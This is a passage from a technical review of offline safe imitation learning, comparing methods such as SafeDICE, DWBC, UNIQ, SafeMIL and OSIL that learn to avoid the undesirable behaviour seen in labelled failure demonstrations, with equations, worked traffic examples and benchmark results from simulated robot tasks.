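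Marking short segments as safe or unsafe would reduce the need for such an assumption. Suppose each trip has 100 steps and 30 per cent of drivers run one red light, which takes a single step. If an evaluator labels whole trips and the learner copies each label to every step, about 30 per cent of the harmless steps get an unsafe label. If the evaluator instead labels segments of ten steps, only the segment with the violation gets an unsafe label, and the share falls to 2.7 per cent.

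A classifier trained on these step labels can serve as a cost function. It would assign a cost near zero to ordinary driving and a cost of 1 to running the light, because running the light occurs only in unsafe segments. However, the evaluator has to make ten judgements per trip instead of one, and the labels still don't show which step is unsafe when several always occur together.

### A difference of two divergences

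For the offline setting, where the agent can't practise, Hoang and colleagues propose in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* to stay close to the successes and far from the failures. If ρ is the policy's occupancy measure, and D and N are the distributions of steps in the successes and failures, they minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,D)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,N),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,D)=\sum_x\rho(x)\log\frac{\rho(x)}{D(x)} .$$

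The number α sets the weight on avoiding failures relative to a weight of 1 on matching successes. Subtracting a divergence could create many separate local minima. Expanding the logarithms shows why this doesn't happen when α is below 1:

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_x\rho(x)\log\rho(x)\;-\;\sum_x\rho(x)\big[\log D(x)-\alpha\log N(x)\big].$$

The second sum is linear in ρ, so it doesn't affect convexity. The function ρ log ρ is convex, or bowl-shaped, and stays convex when multiplied by a positive number. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, and the standard duality methods for convex problems apply. At α = 1 the curved term disappears, leaving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward log(D/N). Above 1 the objective becomes concave. Convexity depends on using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the ρ log ρ terms from the two divergences combine. Hoang and colleagues note that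 other divergences don't guarantee it.

If the learner could choose any distribution over steps, the solution would be

$$\rho(x)\;\propto\; D(x)\left(\frac{D(x)}{N(x)}\right)^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)} .$$

A real policy is more limited, because its actions determine which states it reaches, but the formula shows what failures contribute. Behaviour that is equally common in both sets keeps its relative weight, while the learner exaggerates any difference between the sets. For example, suppose good drivers stop at 95 per cent of red lights and bad drivers at 50 per cent. With α = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the policy stops at 99.7 per cent, more than the good drivers do.

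The learner also exaggerates harmless differences. If the good drivers happen to use the left lane 80 per cent of the time and the bad ones 40 per cent, the same formula raises the share to 96 per cent. The exponent reaches 4 at α = 0.8 and 9 at α = 0.9, so a high weight on failures amplifies these accidental differences more. With a single expert trajectory, some accidental differences are almost inevitable.

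The unlabelled recordings U enter when the same objective is written as

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,U)-\mathbb{E}_\rho[\Psi],\qquad \Psi=\log\frac{D}{U}-\alpha\log\frac{N}{U} .$$

The first term keeps the policy close to behaviour in the pooled successes and unlabelled recordings, and Ψ acts as a reward. Hoang and colleagues get the two ratios by training one classifier to distinguish successes from unlabelled steps and another to distinguish failures from unlabelled steps. They use Ψ to learn a value for each action, then train the policy by weighted behaviour cloning, with more weight on higher-valued actions. To keep training stable, they replace an exponential in the exact objective with a linear approximation, so the algorithm approximates the solution above.

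### What the failures add

Hoang and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets covering simulated walking robots, robot hands and a kitchen task. Each dataset had one labelled expert trajectory and 10 or 25 labelled undesirable ones. The unlabelled set contained all the poor-quality trajectories, plus 30 or 100 expert ones in most tasks and one in the kitchen task. Setting α to zero isolates the effect of the undesirable examples by removing them and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100.

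| Dataset | Without undesirable labels | With undesirable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Relocate (robot hand), cloned data | 34.5 | 92.1 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), medium data | 70.6 | 103.7 |
| Cheetah (running robot), random data | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Door (robot hand), human data | 104.7 | 105.0 |
| Average of all 18 | 78.8 | 94.1 |

The average gain of about 15 points is substantial but uneven, with five datasets accounting for about two-thirds of it and several others leaving little room for improvement. ReCOIL, the best competing method, averaged 56.6 without undesirable labels, and it scored slightly higher than the paper's method on one of the kitchen datasets. An older method that the researchers adapted to use all three kinds of data averaged only 9.2, so supplying failures to an existing algorithm may not be enough to help.

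Failures partly substituted for successes. With one expert trajectory, 10 undesirable trajectories were enough for the best performance. Without any undesirable trajectories, the method needed three to five expert trajectories. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five undesirable trajectories can replace about one expert trajectory. With more expert trajectories, the version without undesirable labels could be outperformed on the walking tasks by ILID, a method that discards recordings unconnected to the expert data.

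This exchange rate may not apply to safety violations. The undesirable trajectories came from random or mediocre policies and other lower-quality recordings, so they were mostly clumsy attempts at the task. A trip that is competent except for a single violation is harder to learn from. The experiments also measured only task performance, so they don't show whether the policy would stay within a cost budget.

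The results also depended on tuning. Hoang and colleagues chose α separately for each dataset, between 0.2 and 0.8. Another setting, β, controls how strongly the policy favours high-value actions. On the Hopper dataset with random data, the score rose from 5 at β = 1 to 20 at β = 15 and 94 at β = 30. Someone who had only recordings couldn't run the policy to find out which value works. *DualCOIL*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, presents the same objective and convexity result.

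### Collisions as negative feedback

In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use failures to judge states but never as examples of how to act. They set the reward by hand, with a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision and a small reward for progress. The learner therefore doesn't have to infer what was wrong with a failed run, which makes the task easier than learning a reward.

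Their method trains its value functions on both successful and collision runs, so states that tend to lead to collisions get low values. The policy then copies only the successful runs, giving more weight to actions that the value functions rate highly. For example, if a robot in a successful run squeezed past an obstacle, the collision data can lower the value of the next state, and the policy will copy that move less. But the policy can't learn a recovery manoeuvre that no successful run contains.

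The researchers trained the policy on 200,000 recorded steps from a simulator, nine-tenths of them from successful runs, and tested it in three simulated rooms.

| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions train only the value functions | 85.3% | 10.9% |
| Same algorithm, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Same algorithm, all data mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Behaviour cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% |

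Adding collisions to the value functions lowered the collision rate by about 1.4 percentage points compared with using successes alone. The standard deviations were 1.6 and 2.7 percentage points, so the difference is within the variation between runs. Mixing all the data gave the worst result, which supports the idea that a policy shouldn't copy failures. But collisions made up 10 per cent of the mixed data and only 1.5 per cent of each batch that trained the new method's value functions, so part of its advantage over mixing may come from using fewer collisions.

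Wang and colleagues also ran the policies on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, without further training. The robots reached their goals with the new method's policy but collided or got stuck with the others. These demonstrations show that the new method's policy can work outside the simulator, but the researchers report no collision rates for them.

Failures helped much less in Wang and colleagues' experiments than in Hoang and colleagues', though the measures differ. One plausible reason is that Wang and colleagues already had about 180,000 steps of successful navigation, whereas Hoang and colleagues labelled a single expert trajectory per task. A large set of successes leaves fewer situations where the learner can learn something new from a failure.

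## Experiments that weight unlabelled behaviour by its likeness to undesirable behaviour

Without labelled successes, the learner has to find good behaviour among the unlabelled recordings. DWBC, SafeDICE and UNIQ first estimate the density ratio N/U for each recorded step. DWBC and SafeDICE use it to filter undesirable behaviour out of the unlabelled set, whereas UNIQ looks for behaviour as different as possible from the undesirable examples.

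### Filtering with a discriminator

The filtering approach grew out of work on rewards for robots. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe two opposite problems with learned rewards. A robot may exploit errors in a reward model and earn high rewards for behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task. In adversarial imitation, a classifier called a discriminator learns to distinguish the robot from the expert, but it may pick up on trivial differences and give a low reward whatever the robot does. Xu and Denil found that positive-unlabelled learning reduced both problems. It treats the robot's attempts as a mixture that may include successes, so the discriminator is less likely to reject them all.

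Discriminator-Weighted Behavioural Cloning (DWBC), from 2022, applies the same kind of training to recorded data. Its original version has a few expert recordings and many unlabelled ones. Jang and colleagues adapted it for *SafeDICE* by putting undesirable recordings in place of the expert ones. Their discriminator d(s,a) minimises

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_N[-\log d]+\mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-d)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_N[-\log(1-d)],$$

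which is the negative-unlabelled loss from earlier, with η as a guess at the undesirable share κ. The policy then clones every unlabelled action with a weight of 1 − d, so an action has less influence the more undesirable it looks.

We can work out the ideal discriminator by minimising the loss separately at each step. (The real discriminator also receives the policy's own probability for the action, which we ignore here.) The result is

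$$d(s,a)=\eta\,\frac{N(s,a)}{U(s,a)},$$

and when η equals κ, this is exactly the probability that the step is undesirable. In the traffic example, where κ is 0.30 and red-light runs have a ratio of 3.33, the correct η gives those runs a weight of zero. With η = 0.10, their weight is 0.67 and the cloned policy still runs the light on 22 per cent of trips. With η = 0.40, the formula would require d to be 1.33, which is impossible for a probability. The loss then has no minimum, and training can lower it indefinitely by pushing d towards 1.

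So η matters a great deal, and it can't be determined from the data without a further assumption. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which uses the positive-unlabelled version of this loss for robot rewards, sets η to 0.5 throughout. Jang and colleagues tried eight values between 0.01 and 0.8 and kept the one whose policy performed best. They report that performance on a simulated walking robot was very sensitive to the choice, and that training was sometimes unstable enough to impair the robot's walking. Their search also gave DWBC an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because comparing the policies requires running them, including the unsafe ones.

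The discriminator may also be inaccurate when one dataset is much larger than the other. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns of biased decision boundaries when expert recordings are heavily outnumbered. Undesirable recordings are outnumbered too. Jang and colleagues' walking task, for example, had 10 labelled trajectories and 2,000 unlabelled ones.

### Subtracting the undesirable part

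SafeDICE starts from the subtraction introduced earlier, D = (U − κN)/(1 − κ). Dividing both sides by U gives the cloning weight:

$$\frac{D(s,a)}{U(s,a)}=\frac{1-\kappa\,N(s,a)/U(s,a)}{1-\kappa}.$$

Suppose each trip has 100 steps, and good and bad drivers differ only in the step at the red light. With κ = 0.30, the formula gives:

| Step | N/U | Weight D/U |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 1 | 1 |
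| Stopping at the red light | 0 | 1.43 |
| Running the red light | 3.33 | 0 |

The learner keeps the ordinary driving in bad trips and discards only the fault. To estimate N/U, SafeDICE trains a classifier c to separate undesirable steps from unlabelled ones. The classifier's ideal output is N/(N + U), so c/(1 − c) estimates N/U. For running the light, c is 0.77.

The numerator 1 − κN/U equals DWBC's weight when η = κ, and dividing by the constant 1 − κ does not change the cloned policy. With perfect estimates, the two methods would therefore learn the same policy. They differ in how they choose κ and how they handle errors.

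When the estimates are wrong, the weighted steps may not describe anything a driver could do. For example, the weights might keep the drive through a junction but remove every approach to it. SafeDICE requires the weighted steps to form a valid occupancy measure, in which visits to each state match the arrivals from earlier states. Among the valid ones, it looks for the occupancy measure closest to the estimated D in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The algorithm learns a number ν(s) for each state to enforce this requirement, and computes

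$$w(s,a)=\exp\!\Big(\log\frac{D(s,a)}{U(s,a)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)-1\Big).$$

A recorded action gets more weight if it leads to a state with a high ν. Finding ν is a convex problem, so training doesn't involve two networks working against each other. The policy then clones the unlabelled actions with weights w. In an ablation on the walking task, removing either the requirement or the labelled undesirable examples made the policy worse.

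### Choosing the undesirable share

SafeDICE sets κ to the largest share that fits the data:

$$\hat\kappa=\min_{(s,a)}\frac{U(s,a)}{N(s,a)} .$$

This estimate is the maximal proportion from the theory of mixtures, and it is correct if some undesirable behaviour never occurs in desirable trajectories. If the rarest such behaviour is ε times as common among desirable steps as among undesirable ones, the estimate is slightly too high. Jang and colleagues say that the total variation distance between the estimated and true D is then at most ε/(1 + ε). Their proof has a sign error, and the correct bound is ε/(1 − ε). The two bounds are nearly equal when ε is small, but for ε = 0.2 they are 0.17 and 0.25.

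The algorithm computes 1/c − 1 for each unlabelled step and takes the minimum, so the estimate depends on the single step that looks most undesirable. Suppose the classifier outputs c = 0.99 for one unlabelled step, perhaps because it closely resembles a labelled one. The estimated κ drops to 0.01, and running the red light gets a weight of 0.98 instead of zero. The policy would then be little better than plain cloning. SafeDICE penalises classifiers whose output changes steeply between similar inputs, which should make such overconfidence less likely.

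Jang and colleagues call the method "hyperparameter-free" because the data determine κ, which removes the need to run several policies to choose it. Designers still have to set the learning rate, the network size, the strength of the classifier penalty and the length of training, but these have less effect than κ on how much undesirable behaviour the policy copies. On the walking task, results varied widely across hand-set values of κ, and the automatic choice did best.

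They also tested biased labels on a small grid, where the undesirable behaviour followed two routes and the labelled and unlabelled sets contained them in different proportions. SafeDICE reportedly avoided both routes completely, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier night-camera example, κ̂ is 0.167 and a daytime red-light run has a ratio of 0.67. Its weight is therefore 1.07, so the policy would copy it slightly more than plain cloning does. The success on the grid may depend on how far the proportions differed, or on how many steps the two routes shared.

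### How well filtering worked

Jang and colleagues recorded trajectories from trained agents, only some of which had learned to avoid costs. In Cartpole, Walker and Quadruped, the agents had to control a simulated machine within limits on its position or joint speed. The undesirable trajectories in these tasks were unsafe but earned almost the same return as the desirable ones. The two other tasks came from Safety Gym, where a robot moves to goals or presses buttons and incurs a cost for entering hazards or touching obstacles. The experiments used 10 to 80 labelled undesirable trajectories and 2,000 to 5,000 unlabelled ones.

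The table compares the average cost of each learned policy with that of the desirable recordings.

| Task | Cloning | DWBC | SafeDICE | Desirable recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 184 | 190 | 155 | 72 |
| Walker | 152 | 106 | 69 | 56 |
| Quadruped | 178 | 167 | 148 | 97 |
| Goal | 51 | 48 | 39 | 14 |
| Button | 98 | 96 | 71 | 12 |

SafeDICE had the lowest cost of the learned policies on every task. On Walker, it closed 87 per cent of the cost gap between plain cloning and the desirable recordings, and none of its trajectories broke the limit, compared with 22 per cent of cloning's. On the other tasks, it closed 26 to 37 per cent of the gap, and 21 to 34 per cent of its trajectories broke the limit. Some of the Cartpole violations were unavoidable because of the cart's starting position. SafeDICE's return stayed within about two points of cloning's on a normalised scale, except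 on Button, where it was 71 against cloning's 89. The desirable recordings for Button earned much less than the undesirable ones, so some loss was to be expected.

The missing labels may not be the main limitation, since a learner given the true reward and cost of every step can still fail to avoid harmful behaviour when it learns only from recordings. COptiDICE, an offline method for constrained problems, received these labels. It had a lower cost than SafeDICE on Cartpole and Quadruped but a higher one on Walker, Goal and Button. On Button its average cost was 111, worse than that of plain cloning.

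The researchers also compared SafeDICE with a preference-based method and with DExperts, which in these tests cloned the unlabelled actions while lowering the probability of the labelled undesirable ones. On Walker, DExperts had a higher average cost than plain cloning (173) and a slightly lower return. It may have done badly because lowering the probability of whole undesirable trajectories also discourages the competent steps within them.

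On Walker, SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as the number of labelled trajectories decreased (50, 20, 10 and 5). DWBC's results changed little with the number of labels, but it remained less safe than SafeDICE. SafeDICE also stayed ahead when the researchers varied the ratio of undesirable to desirable trajectories in the unlabelled set from 4:1 to 1:4.

### Maximising the distance

Hoang and colleagues criticise SafeDICE for imitating whatever is left after the subtraction, which may not be good behaviour if the unlabelled set is poor. *UNIQ* instead looks for a policy as far as possible from the undesirable one. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025) published the method at the NeurIPS conference as *No Experts, No Problem*, with the same overall design. The equations and results below are from the 2024 version.

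UNIQ learns a reward r and a policy π together by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_N[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-H(\pi)+\psi(r),$$

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and ψ penalises extreme rewards. In adversarial imitation, the reward changes to expose differences between the policy and the expert while the policy changes to hide them. Here the training is *cooperative*, since both parts reduce the same loss. The reward goes down for undesirable behaviour and up for whatever the policy does, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher rewards.

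The form of ψ determines which distance the policy maximises. The 2024 version prints it as t − t², where t is the reward, but this term falls without limit as rewards become more extreme. Minimising it would make training diverge, so the formula presumably has a sign error. If we use half the average squared reward over the unlabelled steps instead, the best reward for a policy with occupancy measure ρ is

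$$r(s,a)=\frac{\rho(s,a)-N(s,a)}{U(s,a)} .$$

For whole trips, when the policy matches the unlabelled traffic, lawful trips receive a reward of 1 and red-light runs receive −2.33. Once the policy is fully lawful, the rewards are 1.43 and −3.33, so the preference for lawful trips is stronger.

But distance also favours unusual behaviour. Suppose 60 per cent of unlabelled drivers stop behind the line, 10 per cent pull over and switch off the engine, and 30 per cent run the light. With the same penalty, the distance from the undesirable drivers is

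$$\frac12\sum_x\frac{(\rho(x)-N(x))^2}{U(x)},$$

which is 2.5 for a policy that always stops behind the line and 6.7 for one that always pulls over. Matching the lawful drivers' mixture of the two gives only 2.4. The entropy term encourages variety, but it can add at most 1.1 with three options, which isn't enough to change the order. So the objective can prefer a rare and useless way of being safe to the common one.

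The distance is convex in ρ, so it can have several separate local maxima. Hoang and colleagues avoided this problem in their later method, which uses expert data. UNIQ's loss, however, is neither convex nor concave in the function that the algorithm learns, so different training runs could settle on different policies.

### Inverse Q-learning

UNIQ doesn't train the reward directly. It learns Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. From Q, it computes the value of each state and the reward:

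$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Each Q corresponds to exactly one reward, so searching over Q covers all possible rewards. The best policy for a given Q chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). If stopping at a light has a value 2 higher than running it, the policy stops 88 per cent of the time. Because this policy follows directly from Q, the joint search over rewards and policies reduces to a search over Q alone:

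$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}_U\!\left[\frac{N(s,a)}{U(s,a)}\,r(s,a)\right]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]+\psi(r).$$

The first term is the average reward of undesirable behaviour. There are few labelled steps to average over, so UNIQ uses the unlabelled ones and multiplies each step's reward by N/U. This gives the same average if the ratio is correct. UNIQ doesn't need κ because it doesn't reconstruct the desirable distribution.

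Hoang and colleagues estimate the ratio with two networks, μ₁ and μ₂, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_U[\log(\mu_2-\mu_1\mu_2)]+\mathbb{E}_N[\log(\mu_1-\mu_1\mu_2)].$$

Splitting each logarithm into two parts shows that this amounts to training two ordinary classifiers. One is trained to recognise undesirable steps and converges to N/(N + U), and the other is trained on the unlabelled steps as its target and converges to U/(N + U). Dividing the first output by the second gives N/U, the same ratio that SafeDICE gets from one classifier. The unlabelled steps provide a larger sample for the average, but information about what is undesirable still comes from the small labelled set.

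### From values to a policy

Choosing actions directly from Q is risky offline, because Q may be far too high for actions missing from the data. UNIQ therefore clones the unlabelled actions, weighting each by exp(Q − V) so that actions better than usual for their state count more.

This cloning counts each action as often as the unlabelled drivers took it, so the cloned policy is proportional to exp(Q) multiplied by how often they chose the action. Hoang and colleagues say that the cloning recovers exactly the policy given by Q, which would be true if every action counted once. With the same advantage of 2 for stopping, a policy based on Q alone would run the light 12 per cent of the time. The cloned policy would run it 5.5 per cent of the time if 30 per cent of the unlabelled drivers do, and 35 per cent of the time if 80 per cent do.

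This weakens the paper's claim that training doesn't depend on the quality of the unlabelled data. It also makes the policy less likely to stay safe by acting in the strangest ways, because it gives little weight to actions that are rare in the recordings.

### What UNIQ gained and lost

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on four Safety Gym tasks with two types of robot. The unlabelled set always contained 1,600 undesirable trajectories, along with 1,600, 400 or 100 desirable ones. According to the paper's text, the first difficulty level has the fewest desirable trajectories, but the reported costs rise from the first level to the third, even for plain cloning. The order must be the reverse, with undesirable trajectories making up 50, 80 and 94 per cent of the set. The table gives the return followed by the cost for the lowest and highest of these percentages.

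| Task | Undesirable share | Cloning | DWBC | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 50% | 26.8 / 42.7 | 26.5 / 33.0 | 26.6 / 36.3 | 20.7 / 23.5 |
| Point-Goal | 94% | 27.1 / 51.0 | 27.1 / 50.2 | 27.1 / 50.7 | 26.4 / 40.6 |
| Car-Goal | 50% | 32.0 / 43.4 | 28.1 / 30.5 | 29.8 / 36.4 | 21.0 / 15.4 |
| Car-Goal | 94% | 35.2 / 56.2 | 35.0 / 55.3 | 35.1 / 55.5 | 34.3 / 53.1 |
| Point-Button | 50% | 25.9 / 92.9 | 22.0 / 61.5 | 23.0 / 66.5 | 8.8 / 12.2 |
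| Point-Button | 94% | 30.6 / 130.9 | 30.4 / 131.5 | 30.3 / 128.6 | 14.9 / 55.5 |
| Car-Button | 50% | 14.1 / 132.3 | 10.1 / 101.0 | 11.8 / 116.2 | 2.3 / 35.9 |
| Car-Button | 94% | 24.8 / 223.7 | 24.1 / 220.9 | 24.7 / 232.5 | 14.0 / 144.0 |

UNIQ had both the lowest cost and the lowest return in all 12 settings. Its cost rose with the undesirable share on every task. On Car-Goal it rose from 15.4 to 53.1, close to the cost of plain cloning, as we would expect from a policy that partly imitates the unlabelled recordings.

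DWBC had a lower cost than SafeDICE in 11 of the 12 settings, although SafeDICE had beaten DWBC on all five tasks in Jang and colleagues' tests. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The two methods would be equivalent with perfect estimates, so their ranking probably depends on the data and tuning, and neither paper shows which is better.

At a share of 94 per cent, both filtering methods did about as well as plain cloning. The classifier's ideal outputs help to explain why. They are 1/(1 + κ) for a step that occurs only in undesirable trajectories and 0.5 for ordinary driving. The first is 0.67 when κ = 0.50 but only 0.52 when κ = 0.94, so a small error is enough to hide the difference.

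The researchers also trained UNIQ on two simulated running robots with speed limits, using only five labelled undesirable trajectories. UNIQ again had a clearly lower cost than DWBC and SafeDICE.

### More labels or no unlabelled data

Hoang and colleagues varied the number of labelled undesirable trajectories from 25 to 500 on two Safety Gym tasks, keeping the unlabelled set at 400 desirable and 1,600 undesirable trajectories. More labels generally lowered the cost for every method, most of all for UNIQ. UNIQ's cost fell below that of a policy cloned from desirable trajectories alone, so UNIQ wasn't simply recovering the desirable policy. Hoang and colleagues attribute the lower cost to the fact that UNIQ, unlike ordinary cloning, is explicitly designed to avoid high-cost behaviour.

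The unlabelled set is harder to do without. All three methods copy actions from it, so without it they could clone only the undesirable recordings. For UNIQ, the density ratio would then be 1 everywhere. The weights could still favour some recorded actions over others, but if every labelled driver ran the light, cloning could never produce a driver who stops. A learner could instead choose actions directly from Q, but it would have to rely on values for actions that nobody had recorded.

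### The price of avoiding harm

The tradeoff between safety and usefulness was most extreme on the Button tasks. On Point-Button with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable trajectories, UNIQ's cost was 87 per cent lower than cloning's (12.2 against 92.9), but its return was also 66 per cent lower (8.8 against 25.9). Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding undesirable actions left no high-return options. The undesirable trajectories in these tasks had much higher returns than the desirable ones, so even a perfect copy of the desirable behaviour would have had a lower return than cloning.

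This doesn't explain the loss on Point-Goal, where desirable and undesirable trajectories earned similar returns. A policy that copied only the desirable trajectories would have kept nearly all of the return, but UNIQ's return fell by 23 per cent at the lowest undesirable share. A plausible reason is that the distance objective favours policies that share few steps with the undesirable trajectories, and efficient movement towards the goal is common in both sets.

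Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost budget. If the average cost on Point-Button must stay below 25, only UNIQ's policy qualifies among the four. If a cost of 65 is acceptable, DWBC's policy is better, with a return of 22.0 and a cost of 61.5. Using the cloned policy on 61 per cent of runs and UNIQ's on the rest would give the same average cost as DWBC's, but an average return of only 19.2. None of the methods takes a budget as an input, so the designer has to measure each policy's cost afterwards to check that it is acceptable.

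UNIQ has to get any useful behaviour from the unlabelled recordings, so a known task reward would help. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that maximises its reward while keeping the states it visits as different as possible from those of a bad demonstrator. But the agent would still need to know how much return to give up for extra distance from the demonstrator, and undesirable examples don't contain that information.

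## Experiments that learn an explicit cost function

*SafeMIL* and *OSIL*, both by Burnwal and colleagues, fit an explicit cost for each step instead of estimating a density ratio. The two methods train the cost and the policy differently, but both compare undesirable recordings with unlabelled ones, so both have to handle violations hidden in the unlabelled set.

### Comparing bags of trajectories

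An unlabelled trip may be just as bad as the undesirable trip a learner compares it with. SafeMIL, which Burnwal and colleagues published at the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in 2026, reduces this problem by comparing groups of trips. It uses *multiple-instance learning*, in which a classifier learns from labels on groups of examples, called bags. A bag is positive if at least one example in it is positive, but the label doesn't show which.

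In SafeMIL, the examples are trajectories and "positive" means desirable. Drawing K trajectories from the undesirable set gives a negative bag. Drawing K trajectories from the unlabelled set gives a positive bag if at least one of them is desirable. If α is the desirable share of the unlabelled set, the probability of this is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K .$$

With α = 0.2, a single unlabelled trajectory is desirable 20 per cent of the time. A bag of 8 contains at least one desirable trajectory with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83, and a bag of 16 with probability 0.97.

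The score of a bag is the average estimated total cost of its trajectories:

$$\mathrm{Score}(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t),$$

where ĉ is a neural network with outputs between 0 and 1. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of bags, one undesirable (B_N) and one unlabelled (B_U), and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\mathrm{Score}(B_N)-\mathrm{Score}(B_U)\big)\big].$$

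Burnwal and colleagues state a theorem that, if undesirable trajectories have similar costs, the undesirable bag has the higher score with probability 1 − (1−α)^K. The proof only calculates how often an unlabelled bag contains a desirable trajectory, so it also assumes that the scores already reflect the true costs, which isn't the case for an untrained network. The theorem makes the training target plausible but doesn't show that training will find the true cost.

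The undesirable trajectories also need to have nearly equal costs, because one desirable trajectory has little effect on the average of a large bag. Suppose undesirable trajectories have costs of about 100 and desirable ones have costs of 10. One desirable trajectory in a bag of 8 lowers the average by about 11. If the other seven each have a cost 13 higher than those in the undesirable bag, the unlabelled bag has the higher average.

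Large bags have a less obvious drawback. The score of a very large bag settles at the average total cost in the set it came from, so the loss depends only on the difference between the two averages. Ignoring discounting, this difference is proportional to

$$\sum_{s,a}\big[N(s,a)-U(s,a)\big]\,\hat c(s,a).$$

A flexible network would maximise it by giving a cost of 1 to every step that is more common in undesirable recordings, however small the difference, and 0 to every step that is less common. In the traffic example with fairly drawn labels, 50 per cent of undesirable trips happen at night, compared with 45 per cent of unlabelled trips, so ordinary night driving would get the same cost as running a red light. A lawful night trip of 100 steps would have a total cost of 99, compared with 1 for a daytime trip that ran a red light.

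With single trajectories and an unrestricted score, the earlier log-ratio result applies, so the score rises gradually with the density ratio. Bags therefore reduce the number of misleading comparisons but lose information about how large the ratio is. The main experiments used bags of 128 segments, each five or ten steps long, which is fairly close to the large-bag limit. Restrictions on the network and the length of training probably weaken the effect.

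### Weighting trajectories by their cost

SafeMIL uses the learned cost to decide which unlabelled trajectories to copy. One option is to set a threshold and clone only the trajectories whose estimated total cost is below it. The experiments instead use weighted behaviour cloning, with the weight

$$w(\tau)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The experiments use β = 0.5, so a trajectory whose estimated cost is 1 higher than another's gets about one-seventh as much weight. All the unlabelled data still contribute, but the trajectories with the highest estimated costs have very little influence.

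This weighting avoids one problem with costs learned from comparisons, because adding a constant to every total cost multiplies all the weights by the same number and doesn't change the policy. The scale still matters, since doubling all the costs has the same effect as halving β. The weighting also doesn't use the budget b. A designer who wanted a stricter policy could lower β, but would have to measure the resulting policy's cost to know whether it met the budget.

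The researchers also tried weighting each step by 1 − ĉ, which in principle lets the policy keep the good steps of a bad trajectory. Both weightings gave similar costs and returns on the two tasks tested, Swimmer and Goal.

### Allowing intermediate costs

In *OSIL*, published at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2026, Burnwal and colleagues allow unlabelled trajectories to have any cost. The learner compares single segments instead of bags, and in every training pair the undesirable segment is labelled as costing more than the unlabelled one.

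This hard label is often wrong. The labelled trajectories in the experiments come from the 30 per cent with the highest total cost. If 30 per cent of the unlabelled trajectories are equally extreme, half of those will have a higher total cost than the labelled trajectory they are paired with, so about 15 per cent of the labels on whole trajectories will be false. The error rate for short segments is probably higher, because a segment from a bad trajectory may contain no violation.

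Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that the label is sometimes wrong, but argue that it is reliable on average and say it didn't harm performance in their experiments. The earlier theory partly supports them, since mislabelled pairs of this kind don't necessarily change the best ranking. However, the learner gets the same target whether the undesirable trajectory's cost is 5 higher or 500 higher. It can learn about severity only from how often each kind of behaviour appears in the two sets. The published ablations don't compare the hard label with a softer one, such as a probability of 0.85.

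OSIL's cost model has two parts. An encoder converts each step into a vector z of length 1, and a simple function converts that vector into a cost between 0 and 1. Besides the comparison loss, the encoder has a *contrastive loss*, which makes steps from the same segment similar. For two steps t and t′ from one segment, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_t\cdot z_{t'}/\eta)}{\sum_k\exp(z_t\cdot z_k/\eta)},$$

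where k runs over the steps in the training batch. The loss is small when t is much more similar to t′ than to steps from other segments. The temperature η, set to 0.1, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. If one step has a similarity of 0.9 to t and another has 0.5, their exponentials differ by a factor of 55.

The contrastive loss suits lasting faults such as speeding, but it treats every other segment as different, even one that shows the same fault. It would therefore make the representations of two drivers running red lights less similar, while the comparison loss would still have to give both a high cost.

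### Penalising the policy

OSIL uses the learned cost as a penalty on the policy's own actions. It first learns Q_c(s,a), the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. It then trains the policy to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_U[\log\pi(a\mid s)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))].$$

(Here α is the penalty strength, unlike the α in SafeMIL.) The first term clones the unlabelled actions, while the second discourages actions with a high expected cost. Weighted cloning can only choose among recorded actions, but this penalty can also favour a safer action that nobody took in that state. However, Q_c may be wrong about actions missing from the data.

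Cloning stands in for the unknown reward. If π_U is the policy that produced the unlabelled recordings and J is the expected return, Burnwal and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_U)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_U(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)},$$

where ε is the largest difference that a single action can make to the expected return. A policy that stays close to high-return recordings therefore keeps a high return. The guarantee is loose, however. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum divergence of only 0.01, the return could still fall by 20ε. The bound is also tightest for a policy that copies everything, including the violations, so the penalty has to pull the policy away from the recordings that protect its return.

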